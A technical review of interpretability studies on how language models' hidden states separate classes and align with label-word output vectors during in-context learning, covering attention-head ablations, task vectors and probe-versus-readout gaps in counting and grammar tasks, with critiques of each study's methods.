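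The experiments used Llama2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently, especially when a prompt contains no examples. The datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is subjective (SUBJ), the type of answer a question calls for (TREC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, RTE and CB). Each prompt had either no examples or eight chosen at random, with eight as the default. Most of the detailed results are for Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers.

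### Two stages across the layers

With eight examples, probe accuracy rises quickly in the early layers and then levels off. The directional measures stay low until about that point and then rise together. Effective dimension also rises at first but falls once the directional measures begin to rise. Without examples, probe accuracy is nearly the same, while the directional measures rise much less and effective dimension keeps increasing through the layers. Yang and colleagues call the change between the two stages a phase transition. They found it in all seven models and with 4 to 24 examples.

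The depth of the transition varies widely between tasks. In Llama2-70B, it occurs at about layer 19 for TREC and about layer 52 for SUBJ. The main curves average over all six datasets, so they can't show how sudden the transition is in any one of them.

The directional measures rise together, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four depend on the same gap between the class means. If the published curves follow the printed formula for variance-based alignment, longer hidden states would also raise two of the four measures. Singular alignment does not depend on the length of the hidden states.

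Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 hardly changed probe accuracy, but it steadily improved the directional measures and lowered effective dimension. Choosing the examples most similar to each query also improved alignment and raised accuracy. However, similar texts often share a label, so a model could do better in that experiment just by repeating the most common label in the prompt.

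### The missing label words

Averaged over the six datasets, Llama3-8B answered 0.30 per cent of queries correctly without examples and 76.20 per cent with eight. The three Llama2 models also scored below 0.4 per cent without examples. Since probe accuracy differed so little between the two kinds of prompt, Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment is the main bottleneck when there are no examples. Theorem 1 leaves only two explanations for the gap between the best boundary's accuracy and the model's, a poor label-difference direction and competition from other tokens, and the competition seems to matter more here.

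Three of these datasets have two labels, two have three and one has six, so picking a label at random would be right about 39 per cent of the time on average. An accuracy of 0.30 per cent is therefore unlikely to come from choosing badly between labels. If the model ranks the labels at least as well as random guessing on every dataset, a label was the top token on fewer than 2 per cent of the prompts, and restricting the readout to the labels would have raised accuracy to at least 39 per cent. That increase would close about half the gap without changing any hidden states.

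This failure is understandable given the prompts. A SUBJ prompt without examples is a sentence followed by "Type:", which does not indicate that the answer should be "subjective" or "objective".

The directional measures don't depend on tokens other than the labels, and they also improve with examples, so the examples do more than supply the label words. But the accuracies are computed over the full vocabulary, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from a better direction. Accuracy computed over only the labels would show this.

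### When label words appear

Yang and colleagues also computed output alignment at every layer. On SST-2 it rises at about the same layers as the directional measures, and the other datasets and models show a similar pattern. They call the correlation strong and take it to mean that the layers after the transition write the meaning of the labels into the hidden states.

A correlation across layers between output alignment and the directional measures is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because any two curves that stay low and then climb will correlate. Output alignment could rise because label words begin to score higher than other words, while the directional measures rise because the classes move apart. Comparing different prompts at the same layer would be a better test.

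Decoding the singular vectors gives more direct evidence. Multiplying a singular vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the top token roughly indicates what the direction represents. On SST-2, the top ten singular vectors gave unrelated tokens at layer 20, but "negative" appeared in second place at layer 21. On SUBJ, "objective" first appeared at layer 52. The results for RTE, whose labels are "true" and "false", were less clear. The closest match at layer 22 was "correct", in a list with fragments such as "urch" and "aqu".

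The arbitrary sign of singular vectors complicates this method. Flipping a vector's sign flips the sign of every score, so the token that scored lowest becomes the top token. A label word could therefore be missing from the top tokens at one layer and appear at the next only because the software returned the opposite sign. Decoding both each vector and its negative would solve the problem.

In the last few layers, output alignment drops slightly. To find out why, Yang and colleagues took each singular vector $v$ from one layer and projected it onto the space spanned by the singular vectors of the next layer, whose matrix is $V_\ell$. The length of the projection,

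$$\lVert V_\ell V_\ell^\top v \rVert,$$

is 1 if the next layer keeps the whole direction and 0 if it removes it. In most layers after the transition, the directions with the longest projections include label words. At layer 80, label words are instead among the directions with the shortest projections, such as "subject" on SUBJ and "maybe" on SNLI. The reversal isn't complete, since "description" is still among the retained words on TREC.

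The proposed explanation for the dip is that late layers favour frequent words with little meaning, as earlier research had found. This could lower accuracy over the full vocabulary without affecting the choice between labels, so a readout restricted to the labels might show no dip.

### Symbols instead of label words

In another experiment, the examples used symbols as labels. On SST-2, "@" stood for "negative" and "#" for "positive", and the correct answer to the query was also a symbol. Accuracy fell, and the directional measures rose much less after the transition.

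On SNLI, "False" appeared among the decoded tokens at layer 24, but "@" and "#" didn't appear until layer 45. On SST-2, "positive" appeared at layer 25 and the first symbol at layer 41. After that, symbols and ordinary label words both appeared among the decoded tokens up to the final layers. At layer 80 on SST-2, "positive" was the top token for three of the ten singular vectors, and neither symbol was the top token for any.

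Low directional alignment therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to identify the sentiment of a review. Here the hidden states seem to represent sentiment along the direction for "positive" and "negative", while the measures use the direction for "#" and "@". Effective dimension still rose and then fell although alignment with the symbols stayed low, so a fall in effective dimension is not a reliable sign of alignment with the labels in the prompt.

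### Keeping only ten directions

If the layers after the transition gradually remove irrelevant information, removing it earlier should improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by denoising the hidden states. They subtracted the mean state, kept only the components along the top ten singular vectors, added the mean back and applied the unembedding matrix. Accuracy rose by more than 10 per cent in some layers, mainly those soon after the transition.

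The result is informative because denoising could easily have lowered accuracy. In case C of the four clouds in the previous section, the irrelevant north–south variation is larger than the variation along $u$, so keeping only the top singular vector would delete the difference between the classes and reduce accuracy to chance. The gains in Llama2-70B suggest that most of the useful label information was in the ten directions with the most variance. Unlike singular alignment, this test doesn't require $u$ to match any one of them.

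Denoising can help by removing noise along $u$ or by removing variation that lets other tokens outscore the labels on some queries. It doesn't help against a token that outscores the labels by the same amount on every query, because that advantage is in the mean state, which is added back.

The number of directions needed depends on the task. With two labels, keeping a single direction sometimes preserved or improved accuracy. With three labels, keeping only one or two directions could lower accuracy in later layers, and with TREC's six labels it lowered accuracy in every layer. Six unembedding vectors can differ along five independent directions, so one or two directions can't preserve all the differences. Denoising helped more on the sentiment and question-type datasets than on those about whether one sentence follows from another.

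### Removing attention heads

Attention heads move information between hidden states at different positions. Each layer has many heads. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current hidden state. A head's attention to a position is the weight of that position in the average.

Two types of attention head can work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. A previous-token head at B copies information about A into B's hidden state. When A appears again, an induction head attends to B because B's hidden state contains information about A, and copies B as the prediction.

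*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this process for classification prompts. First, the model forms a summary of each text at the colon that follows it. Some heads then copy the summary to the label after the colon. Later heads attend to labels whose summaries resemble the query and copy those labels to the query's colon.

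They tested the first step in Llama 3 and Falcon models by assigning each hidden state to the class with the nearest mean. This rule classified states at the colon accurately, so the class information was linearly available there. The second step copied wrong labels almost as strongly as correct ones. A mislabeled example can therefore pass its label to similar queries, although the process also uses the other examples in the prompt.

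Yang and colleagues scored every head for each role. The previous-token score is the total attention from each position in a query to the one before it. The induction score is the total attention from the final colon to the labels in the examples. It includes attention to all the labels, whether or not their texts resemble the query, so a high score shows that a head attends to labels but doesn't establish that it matches patterns.

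They then set the outputs of the top 10 per cent of heads of each type to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the average accuracy over the six datasets with eight examples.

| Model | All heads (%) | Without previous-token heads (%) | Without induction heads (%) | Without random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 75.13 | 10.59 | 0.70 | 48.15 |
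| Llama2-13B | 74.79 | 23.19 | 1.16 | 73.49 |
| Llama2-70B | 80.57 | 33.11 | 2.50 | 79.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.20 | 31.49 | 0.00 | 47.86 |
| Llama3-70B | 81.09 | 26.89 | 0.92 | 77.89 |
| Gemma-2B | 66.16 | 16.24 | 1.20 | 36.48 |
| Gemma-7B | 79.06 | 25.60 | 5.66 | 40.82 |

Removing induction heads left probe accuracy largely intact but reduced all the alignment measures. The models' accuracy fell close to its level without examples, far below the 39 per cent expected from guessing among the labels, because the models had mostly stopped producing label words. Removing previous-token heads reduced probe accuracy, mean-based alignment and composite alignment, but barely changed the other directional measures. Yang and colleagues infer that previous-token heads separate the queries in early layers and that induction heads later align them with the labels.

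The controls support this best in the larger models. Llama2-70B lost less than 2 percentage points when random heads were removed, but the two Gemma models, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B lost between 27 and 38. In these four models, some of the damage from removing previous-token or induction heads probably comes from losing a tenth of all heads, whichever heads they are. Setting a head's output to zero can also give later layers a hidden state unlike any they normally receive. Replacing each output with its average would disturb those layers less.

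When the prompt had no examples, removing previous-token heads still lowered both separability and alignment. Removing induction heads had almost no effect, as expected when there are no labels to copy. Previous-token heads therefore seem to help the model process the query itself, in addition to any part they play in learning from examples.

The famous-people dataset tests accuracy when the model can't copy the right label, because none of the four examples in each prompt has the query's profession. Llama2-70B still gave the right profession for 57.78 per cent of names. Removing previous-token heads reduced this to 1.11 per cent, while removing induction heads reduced it only to 37.78 per cent. When at least one example had the right profession, accuracy with all heads was 78.89 per cent.

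Of the other models, only Llama3-70B clearly showed the same order, although Yang and colleagues describe the other models' results as similar. In Llama3-8B, removing induction heads did more damage. In the remaining four models, the results of the two removals differed by at most two names out of 90. The experiment shows that models can infer a profession missing from the examples, but it doesn't establish which type of head matters more.

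### Separating the label set from the choice of label

Induction heads could raise accuracy by making all the labels more likely or by favouring the right one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by three of the same four researchers (Yang, Cho and Inoue), separates these effects into task recognition, which is working out which words are possible answers, and task learning, which is working out which of them is correct for the query.

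Their method, Task Subspace Logit Attribution, gives each head two scores. Let $a$ be the vector that a head adds at the final colon, and let $W_Y$ contain the unembedding vectors of the labels as its rows. The matrix

$$P = W_Y^\top (W_Y W_Y^\top)^{-1} W_Y$$

projects a vector onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The task-recognition score is the length of the projected output:

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert.$$

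With $m$ labels, of which $y^*$ is the right one, the task-learning score is

$$\text{TL} = \frac{1}{\lVert P a \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{y \ne y^*} (w_{y^*} - w_y) \cdot a.$$

The sum measures how much the head raises the right label's logit relative to the others. Dividing by the TR score removes the effect of how much of the output lies in the label space. With two labels, the TL score depends only on the angle between the projected output and $u$, up to a constant factor.

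The next table gives a three-dimensional example. The label vectors are $(1, 2, 0)$ for "positive" and $(-1, 2, 0)$ for "negative", and the correct label is "positive".

| Head output | Added to "positive" | Added to "negative" | TR score | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3, 4) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.04 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0, 4) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.01, 0, 4) | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 2 |
| (0, −3, 0) | −6 | −6 | 3 | 0 |

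The first two heads contribute equally to the choice between the labels, since both favour the right label over the wrong one by 1, but only the first makes both labels much more likely. An older method, direct logit attribution, would rank heads for task learning by how much they raise the right label alone, so it would put the first head far ahead of the second.

The table also shows two weaknesses of the scores. The third head has the highest possible TL score but almost no effect on the logits. The fourth head makes both labels less likely but still has a high TR score, because the score is based on a length, which has no sign.

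The TR score also depends on the component that all unembedding vectors share. Subtracting $(0, 2, 0)$ from every row of the unembedding matrix leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the label space to a single line. The first head's TR score then falls from 3.04 to 0.5, and the fourth head's falls from 3 to 0. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from each label vector before computing the score would remove this dependence.

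The experiments covered six models, including Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, and seven datasets. The researchers measured recognition as the share of answers that are one of the labels, which is the first factor in the earlier formula for full-vocabulary accuracy.

In Llama3-8B, removing the 3 per cent of heads with the highest TR scores reduced the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. Removing the heads with the highest TL scores reduced that share by only about 10 points but lowered accuracy by about 30 points. These largely separate effects are good evidence that the scores work in practice despite their weaknesses. The effects were less separate for heads chosen by direct logit attribution, because most of the heads it identified as task-learning heads raised the logits of all the labels.

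The scores also help explain the earlier results for induction heads. On average, the top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked in roughly the top 20 per cent for task recognition, but about the middle for task learning, as a random selection would. Removing them had much the same effect as removing task-recognition heads. In these models, induction heads mainly seem to make the model answer with one of the labels. This fits the earlier study, in which removing them reduced accuracy to near zero.

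Changing the prompts gave further support. Scrambling the letters of the example texts destroys the link between texts and labels. With scrambled texts, removing task-learning heads made little difference, but removing task-recognition heads still did great damage. When numbers replaced the label words, removing the task-recognition heads found with the original labels had much less effect, which suggests that recognising a new set of labels relies partly on other heads.

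The heads may still generalise to words with related meanings. When the SST-2 labels were changed to "favourable" and "unfavourable", removing the heads found with "positive" and "negative" harmed performance more than removing those found by direct logit attribution, in every model except Qwen2.5-32B.

### Adding one vector to every query

If a model given no examples mainly lacks the label words, adding a suitable vector to its hidden states should help. Yang and colleagues averaged the output of each top induction head over 50 prompts with eight examples each, then summed the averages. The result is a task vector, a vector that carries information about a task from one prompt to another. Adding it at layer 30 of Llama2-70B substantially raised accuracy on prompts without examples. They measured accuracy on queries other than the 50 used to build the vector.

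The vector can't improve directional alignment at layer 30 itself, although Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to improved alignment. Every query receives the same vector, and shifting all the hidden states equally changes none of the four directional measures, as the shifted version of case A showed. The shift can immediately change how the labels score against other tokens and where the classes lie relative to the threshold. Any improvement in the directional measures has to come from how later layers process the shifted states.

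*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* compared vectors made by averaging the outputs of task-recognition heads with vectors made the same way from task-learning heads. The task-recognition vectors consistently brought accuracy on prompts without examples close to the level with examples, while the task-learning vectors helped less. This fits the idea that recognition is the main problem, but averaging also puts task-learning heads at a disadvantage. If a head pushes towards "positive" on positive reviews and towards "negative" on negative ones, the two pushes mostly cancel in its average output.

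Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, ran a related experiment on Llama-3-8B that shows more about the direction. They took the difference between the hidden states with and without examples and averaged it over all queries to get a vector $\bar c$. They then scored each token $v$ for a query whose hidden state without examples is $q_i$ as

$$r_v = w_v \cdot q_i + \lambda\, w_v \cdot \bar c,$$

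where the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added vector. On SST-2 this score reached about 86 per cent accuracy, compared with about 95 per cent for the model with examples.

Subtracting the score of "negative" from that of "positive" gives

$$(w_+ - w_-) \cdot q_i + \lambda\,(w_+ - w_-) \cdot \bar c.$$

Only the first term varies between reviews, and it comes from the hidden state without examples. The second term moves the threshold by the same amount for every review, so it can't change their order along $u$. So for this model and dataset, the states without examples at the best layer must already have been at least 86 per cent separable along the label-difference direction with a suitable threshold, even though Llama3-8B's average accuracy without examples was close to zero in the other study.

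The figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many combinations of layers and values of $\lambda$. Accuracy was also much lower on TREC and on AG-News, a news-topic dataset with four labels. The examples may therefore improve the direction more when there are more labels.

### A replication with a different cosine

Choraria and colleagues also tried to replicate the two-stage pattern on SST-2, AG-News and TREC. They measured separability with a logistic regression probe, as in the original study, and measured alignment as the cosine between each hidden state and the unembedding vector of its correct label. Probe accuracy rose and peaked in the early to middle layers, while the cosine increased only in the final layers.

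The replication confirms that class information becomes linearly decodable well before the states point towards the label. It supports the findings on directional alignment less strongly, because a cosine with a single label vector can rise without the states better distinguishing "positive" from "negative". The timing also differs. In Llama2-70B, the directional measures begin to rise on SST-2 at about a quarter of the model's depth. The different measure, the different model, or both could explain the difference in timing.

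The same experiments give clearer evidence about label words. Choraria and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each layer's hidden states and calculated how many tokens effectively shared the probability. The probability became concentrated on the label set in later layers only when the prompt included examples; otherwise it stayed spread over many tokens.

### Labels along high-variance directions

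In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns some labels more easily because of how its hidden states vary. They made the labels from the hidden states to avoid using familiar categories. They chose a layer and one of its principal components, which are the singular vectors of the centred states, ordered by variance. They then gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on which side of zero its hidden state fell along that component. The model was given sentences with these labels and had to predict the label of a new sentence.

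The tests used eight instruction-tuned models, from Llama3 3B to Qwen3.5 27B. Accuracy improved much faster for labels based on the first, second, fourth and eighth components than for those based on the 32nd, 128th and 512th. Labels based on a probe's direction for the dataset's real categories were also easy to learn. The differences persisted even with several hundred examples.

All these labels are perfectly separable at the layer that defines them, because a flat boundary produced them. The maximum separability $S^*$ is therefore 100 per cent for both the easy and the hard labels, so it can't explain which ones the model learns. Variance along the direction that defines the labels does predict which ones it learns, but that direction isn't the label-difference direction $u$, so the result doesn't test variance-based alignment.

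Xiong and colleagues found that the models' answers most resembled those of a learner that averages the states in each class and picks the class with the nearest average. A rough calculation shows why such a learner would struggle with low-variance labels. Suppose the states are normally distributed, component $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the variance, and the effective dimension is ED. The learner then needs about

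$$\frac{0.8}{p_k^2 \times \text{ED}}$$

examples per class to reach 75 per cent accuracy, ignoring errors in the threshold. With an effective dimension of 20, this is 16 examples for a component with 5 per cent of the variance, but 1,600 for one with 0.5 per cent. A tenfold drop in variance requires a hundred times as many examples, because the averages then mostly reflect chance differences along other components.

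Variance may not fully explain the difference. The leading components are also more likely to correspond to something the model represents clearly, such as the topic or tone of a sentence, while the 512th may have no simple meaning. Other learners using the same hidden states achieved higher accuracy than the models did, so the models didn't fully use the information available in those states.

Accuracy also correlated strongly with several properties of the final-layer states. The correlation was 0.83 for a measure of how easily a linear boundary can separate the classes and −0.87 for the dimension of the variation within each class. These correlations pool data across models, components, layers and numbers of examples. Adding examples tends to improve both accuracy and geometry, so the correlations don't show that better geometry causes higher accuracy.

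### When the pattern appears during training

Yang and colleagues studied only finished models and did not establish when the two stages emerge during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) addresses a related question using training checkpoints of the Pythia models. A probe could detect from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output layer could use this information to choose the right verb form. The paper highlights this gap at training step 512.

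The study applied output layers from later checkpoints to earlier hidden states to test whether the output layer was lagging behind the hidden states. For Pythia-1B at step 256, using the output layer from step 1,000 reduced next-word prediction loss by 1.50 nats. At step 512, it reduced the loss by only 0.15 nats. Early hidden states therefore contained information that the output layer couldn't yet use well.

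When the checkpoints are further apart, the result depends on the coordinates. Applying the final checkpoint's output layer to Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000 raised accuracy on verb forms from 0.800 to 0.925. Rotating that layer to match the step-1,000 output layer as closely as possible reduced accuracy to 0.566. The gain therefore came partly from how the final output vectors were oriented in the space of hidden states.

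## Answers that probes find and the output layer misses

A probe can classify a model's hidden states almost perfectly while the model's own answers are close to chance. This can happen because the output layer uses the wrong direction, a fixed offset favours one answer, tokens outside the answer set score highest, or the output layer has not finished learning. Studies of counting, grammar, text classification and secret words all report large gaps, but the causes are not all the same.

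### Counting cats

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave language models short passages followed by questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Most of the results come from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When it had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it answered 13.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. A probe on the last token's hidden state in an early layer was correct on 98.7 per cent.

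The probe is a ridge regression, which predicts the count as a linear function of the hidden state and penalises large weights. Garcia also trained probes on states averaged over all tokens that mention a cat. These probes reached an R² of 0.997, while logit-lens accuracy on the same averages peaked at 23.4 per cent. At the last token, logit-lens accuracy peaked at 41.6 per cent. About one in six of these prompts has the answer 12, which Qwen3-8B writes as two tokens, so a one-token readout is a poor test for those prompts.

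Averaging the states makes counting unusually easy for a probe. If each cat's state records how many cats have appeared so far, the average of 1, 2, …, $n$ is $(n+1)/2$, so a linear probe can recover the total from the average even though only the last cat's state contains it. The output layer never receives this average, so the results at the last token are more relevant.

R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true counts, so it also isn't an accuracy. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, this variance is 6.67. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the predictions to the nearest whole number gives roughly the following accuracies.

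| R² | Typical error | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 0.22 | 98% |
| 0.96 | 0.52 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 46% |
| 0.50 | 1.83 | 22% |

This agrees well with one of Garcia's own comparisons. A probe on the first layer had an R² of 0.960, and choosing the digit from its predictions gave 65.6 per cent accuracy. The paper's suggested minimum for diagnosing a readout problem is an R² of 0.50, which is much too low for a task that needs the exact count.

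The gap in counting remains when both methods are scored by accuracy on the same states. A logistic regression on the final layer's states identified the count with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for the model's own output vectors for the digits.

### Is the count at right angles to the digits?

According to Garcia, the output layer can't read the count because the model stores it along a direction orthogonal to the output vectors for the digits. The mean absolute cosine between the probes' weights and the output vectors for numbers was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions, and no layer exceeded 0.032.

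The trouble with this explanation is that the cosines are also tiny in settings where the model counts well.

| Setting, all with Qwen3-8B | Mean absolute cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, artificial passages | 0.016 | 13.7%, choosing among digits |
| Digit vectors fine-tuned on arithmetic | 0.010 | 18.0% |
| Digit vectors fine-tuned on counting | 0.028 | 51.5% |
| Original model, more natural passages | 0.015 | 88.7%, within 15 generated tokens |
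| Attention layers fine-tuned on counting | 0.007 at layer 2 | 96.0%, choosing among digits |

The last row is the most telling. Garcia fine-tuned the attention layers with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. The model then counted almost perfectly, although the probe's direction at layer 2 was still nearly orthogonal to the digits. Orthogonality in an early layer therefore can't be what prevents a correct answer, since later layers can move the count into a direction that the output layer reads. (The result for natural passages is less clear-cut, because the model could generate other text before its answer.)

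Late layers provide a better test. At layers 31 to 35, Garcia compared the digit vectors with four kinds of probe direction. The cosines were 0.011 for ridge regression, 0.016 for linear discriminant analysis, 0.038 for differences between class means and 0.040 for principal components. The last two are about three times the random average, although the paper describes all four as near or below random. A random direction has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of reaching 0.038 against a given vector.

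A natural explanation for the split is that ridge regression and discriminant analysis find the weights that best extract the count, while class means and principal components describe how the states vary. The count may therefore shift the late states slightly towards the digit vectors even though the best weights for extracting it point elsewhere.

Garcia's positive control also suggests caution about ridge weights. A probe trained to predict the model's own next token had a mean cosine of 0.115 with the output vectors. In the final layer, those vectors determine the next token, so a probe that recovered the model's readout would have a cosine close to 1. The 0.115 is detectably above random, but the control also shows that a probe can predict an output well with weights that barely resemble the vectors producing it.

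### Reading a number line

Averaging absolute cosines also discards the order of the digits, which is essential for reading a count. Suppose the final state is $(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the count and the second coordinate is constant. Give digit $k$ the output vector $(k, -k^2/2)$. Its logit is

$$kx - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-k)^2}{2},$$

which is largest for the digit closest to $x$. A linear output layer can therefore read a count perfectly from a single direction.

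Subtracting $(5, 0)$ from all nine vectors doesn't change which digit scores highest. The vectors' components along the count direction then run from −4 for "1" to 4 for "9". The component for "5" is zero, so its vector is orthogonal to the count direction, but the readout still works. The readout depends on whether these components rise from one digit to the next by enough to outweigh other variation in the states.

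In another of Garcia's tasks, the model had to find the largest number in a passage. The probe's mean absolute cosine with the digit vectors was 0.019, statistically indistinguishable from random. Its cosine with a direction representing the digits' order was 0.088, far above random. For counting, comparing the probe with this order direction would be a more useful test than taking another average over separate digits.

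The claim that misalignment worsens with scale is even weaker. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, Garcia reports a cosine of 0.006 in one comparison and 0.011 in another. Two random directions in that model's 5,120 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.011, and about a third of such pairs would have one as low as 0.006. Averaging over the nine digit vectors adds much less evidence than nine independent comparisons would, because the vectors are similar to one another, with a mean cosine of 0.735 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

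### Retraining nine output vectors

Changing the output layer gives more direct evidence than measuring angles. Garcia retrained only the nine digit vectors, which contain 36,864 numbers, and left the rest of Qwen3-8B unchanged. Accuracy when choosing among digits rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent. Since the hidden states were the same, they must already have contained information that the old digit vectors did not extract.

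The remaining errors probably reflect the retraining more than the hidden states. Accuracy was at least 80 per cent for counts of 1 to 3, fell to 31 per cent for 7, and rose to 72 per cent for 9. Garcia attributes the low accuracy on the middle counts to competition from spaces, punctuation and other tokens. But these accuracies are based on comparing only the nine digits, so other tokens can't affect them.

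A least-squares fit could produce roughly this pattern. Suppose the retraining gave each digit a target of 1 when it was the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the counts lie evenly along a line, the best straight-line prediction for digit $k$ is

$$\frac19 + \frac{(k-5)(x-5)}{60}.$$

"9" scores highest for any count above 5, and "1" scores highest for any count below 5, so the middle digits never have the highest score alone. Other dimensions in real hidden states can reduce this problem. A second method, which adjusted the vectors by gradient descent, did somewhat better at 67.5 per cent. The logistic regression got 100 per cent on final-layer states, which suggests that nine well-fitted vectors could do better still, if the regression's prompts were as difficult.

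Competition from other tokens explains a different part of the failure. Over the full vocabulary, the original model never gave the right digit as its top token. Doubling or tripling the lengths of the digit vectors raised this accuracy to 26.5 per cent, close to the 26.8 per cent the original model achieved in that experiment when it could choose only digits. This change multiplies every digit's logit by the same positive number, so it can help digits rank above other tokens but can't help the right digit rank above the wrong ones. Adding a constant to all nine digit logits would separate the two problems more simply.

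With the retrained vectors, the model scored 0 per cent when it generated text freely, always taking the top token. Garcia concludes that fixing generation requires changes to earlier layers. However, the paper's main table gives the retrained vectors 60.3 per cent accuracy over the full vocabulary. This seems inconsistent with the 0 per cent score, because the first generated token is the highest-scoring token in the full vocabulary.

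An appendix helps to resolve the contradiction. Vectors fitted by ridge regression scored 63.5 per cent among digits but 0 per cent over the full vocabulary, and the model generated no digit in its first eight tokens. The 60.3 per cent comes from vectors trained specifically to score higher than other tokens. The failure in generation therefore probably came from vectors that weren't trained this way, and it doesn't show that the output layer alone cannot produce the count.

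### Why training might leave the count unread

Garcia suggests that training does little to align digits' output vectors with a count because digits in the training data rarely follow counting questions and mostly appear in dates, lists and other contexts. The fine-tuning results fit this idea. Three thousand steps of arithmetic training barely changed the cosine, while training on counting raised it from 0.007 to 0.028.

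The paper goes further and argues that orthogonality is stable, because the gradient along the count direction vanishes once the vectors are orthogonal to it. This doesn't follow. If $c$ is a unit vector along the count direction, the derivative of the loss with respect to the component of $w_k$ along $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_k - \mathbb{1}[y = k])\,(h \cdot c)\big],$$

where $y$ is the actual next token. This is zero when the model's errors on digit $k$ are uncorrelated with the count, whatever the angle between $w_k$ and $c$. On counting questions that the model gets wrong, the errors usually do correlate with the count. The gradient is small in ordinary training because such questions are rare, which is enough to explain the result without a stable equilibrium.

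### How much the protocol matters

The same unmodified model scores very differently across Garcia's paper. Its accuracy in free generation is 0.1, 7.2, 25.5 or 38.8 per cent, depending on the prompt format and the number of tokens allowed. The correct digit typically ranks between 9th and 93rd in the vocabulary in one analysis and around 55,000th in another. Retraining the digit vectors gives 60.7 per cent in the main experiment and 93.8 per cent in an older one. Garcia warns against comparing some of these figures, but it is hard to tell which differences come from the model and which from the measurement. Because the paper has a single author, an independent replication would be particularly valuable.

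Some of the fine-tuning results also contradict Garcia's argument that LoRA improves counting by raising the right digit's rank in the final layer's readout. In a comparison with one random seed, training only the feed-forward layers gave 96.0 per cent accuracy in generation with a rank of 3,384, while training only the attention keys gave 49.5 per cent with a rank of 1. A model can't choose the right digit 96 per cent of the time if that digit typically ranks thousands of places down, so the rank and the accuracy must have been measured at different positions or on different prompts.

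The evidence points to two faults in Qwen3-8B. Other tokens get higher logits than the digits, which accounts for the failure over the full vocabulary, and the output layer also ranks the digits incorrectly. The second fault could come from wrong unembedding directions or from a fixed preference for certain digits. On the task of finding the largest number, the model always answered "1", which is consistent with a fixed preference. Subtracting each digit's average logit would show how much of the counting failure comes from such a preference, and it would require fitting only nine numbers instead of 36,864.

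### A preference for "1"

Fixed preferences are easier to see in a study of letter counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. The base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost every question, while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly.

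Probes on the word's last token recovered the count with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers. The test words were absent from the training data, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising words. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80 per cent at the last token of the prompt. Some of the information therefore doesn't reach the position where the model answers, so even a perfect output layer would make mistakes. In Garcia's passages, by contrast, the count was almost fully decodable at the last token.

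Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers actively suppress the right answer. They applied the logit lens at each layer and subtracted the right answer's probability from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. The difference grew sharply in the last layers. But they calculated it only for questions the model got wrong, so it had to be positive at the end. In earlier layers, the lens often spreads probability over thousands of tokens, so both probabilities, and the difference between them, can be close to zero. The rise shows that the wrong answer becomes likely late, which could happen without any component suppressing the right one.

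A separate experiment gives modest support for suppression. Datta and colleagues took the output of one attention head on a prompt and inserted it into a run on an altered version of that prompt. For a head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer, this made the original prompt's correct answer less likely relative to its competitors. An even simpler description fits most of the Qwen and Gemma models' behaviour: the last layers add a constant advantage to "1". This can't explain the Llama models' varied answers, which suggest a poor readout direction, lost information or both.

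### Grammar early in training

An output layer can also fail because it is still learning. *Learning to Read Out* studies this in partly trained Pythia models, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". In Pythia-6.9B at training step 512, where the previous section noted a gap, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between the two verbs was at chance.

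No noun appeared in both the probe's training and test prompts, so the probe had to generalise to new nouns. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone scored near chance. The comparison between the verbs ignores all other tokens, so competition from them can't explain the gap.

When a logit changes between two checkpoints, the hidden state and the output vector have usually both changed:

$$\Delta z = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w.$$

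Applying a later checkpoint's unembedding matrix to an earlier checkpoint's hidden states isolates the second term. The paper calls this a readout swap. If no later matrix helps, the hidden states still have to change.

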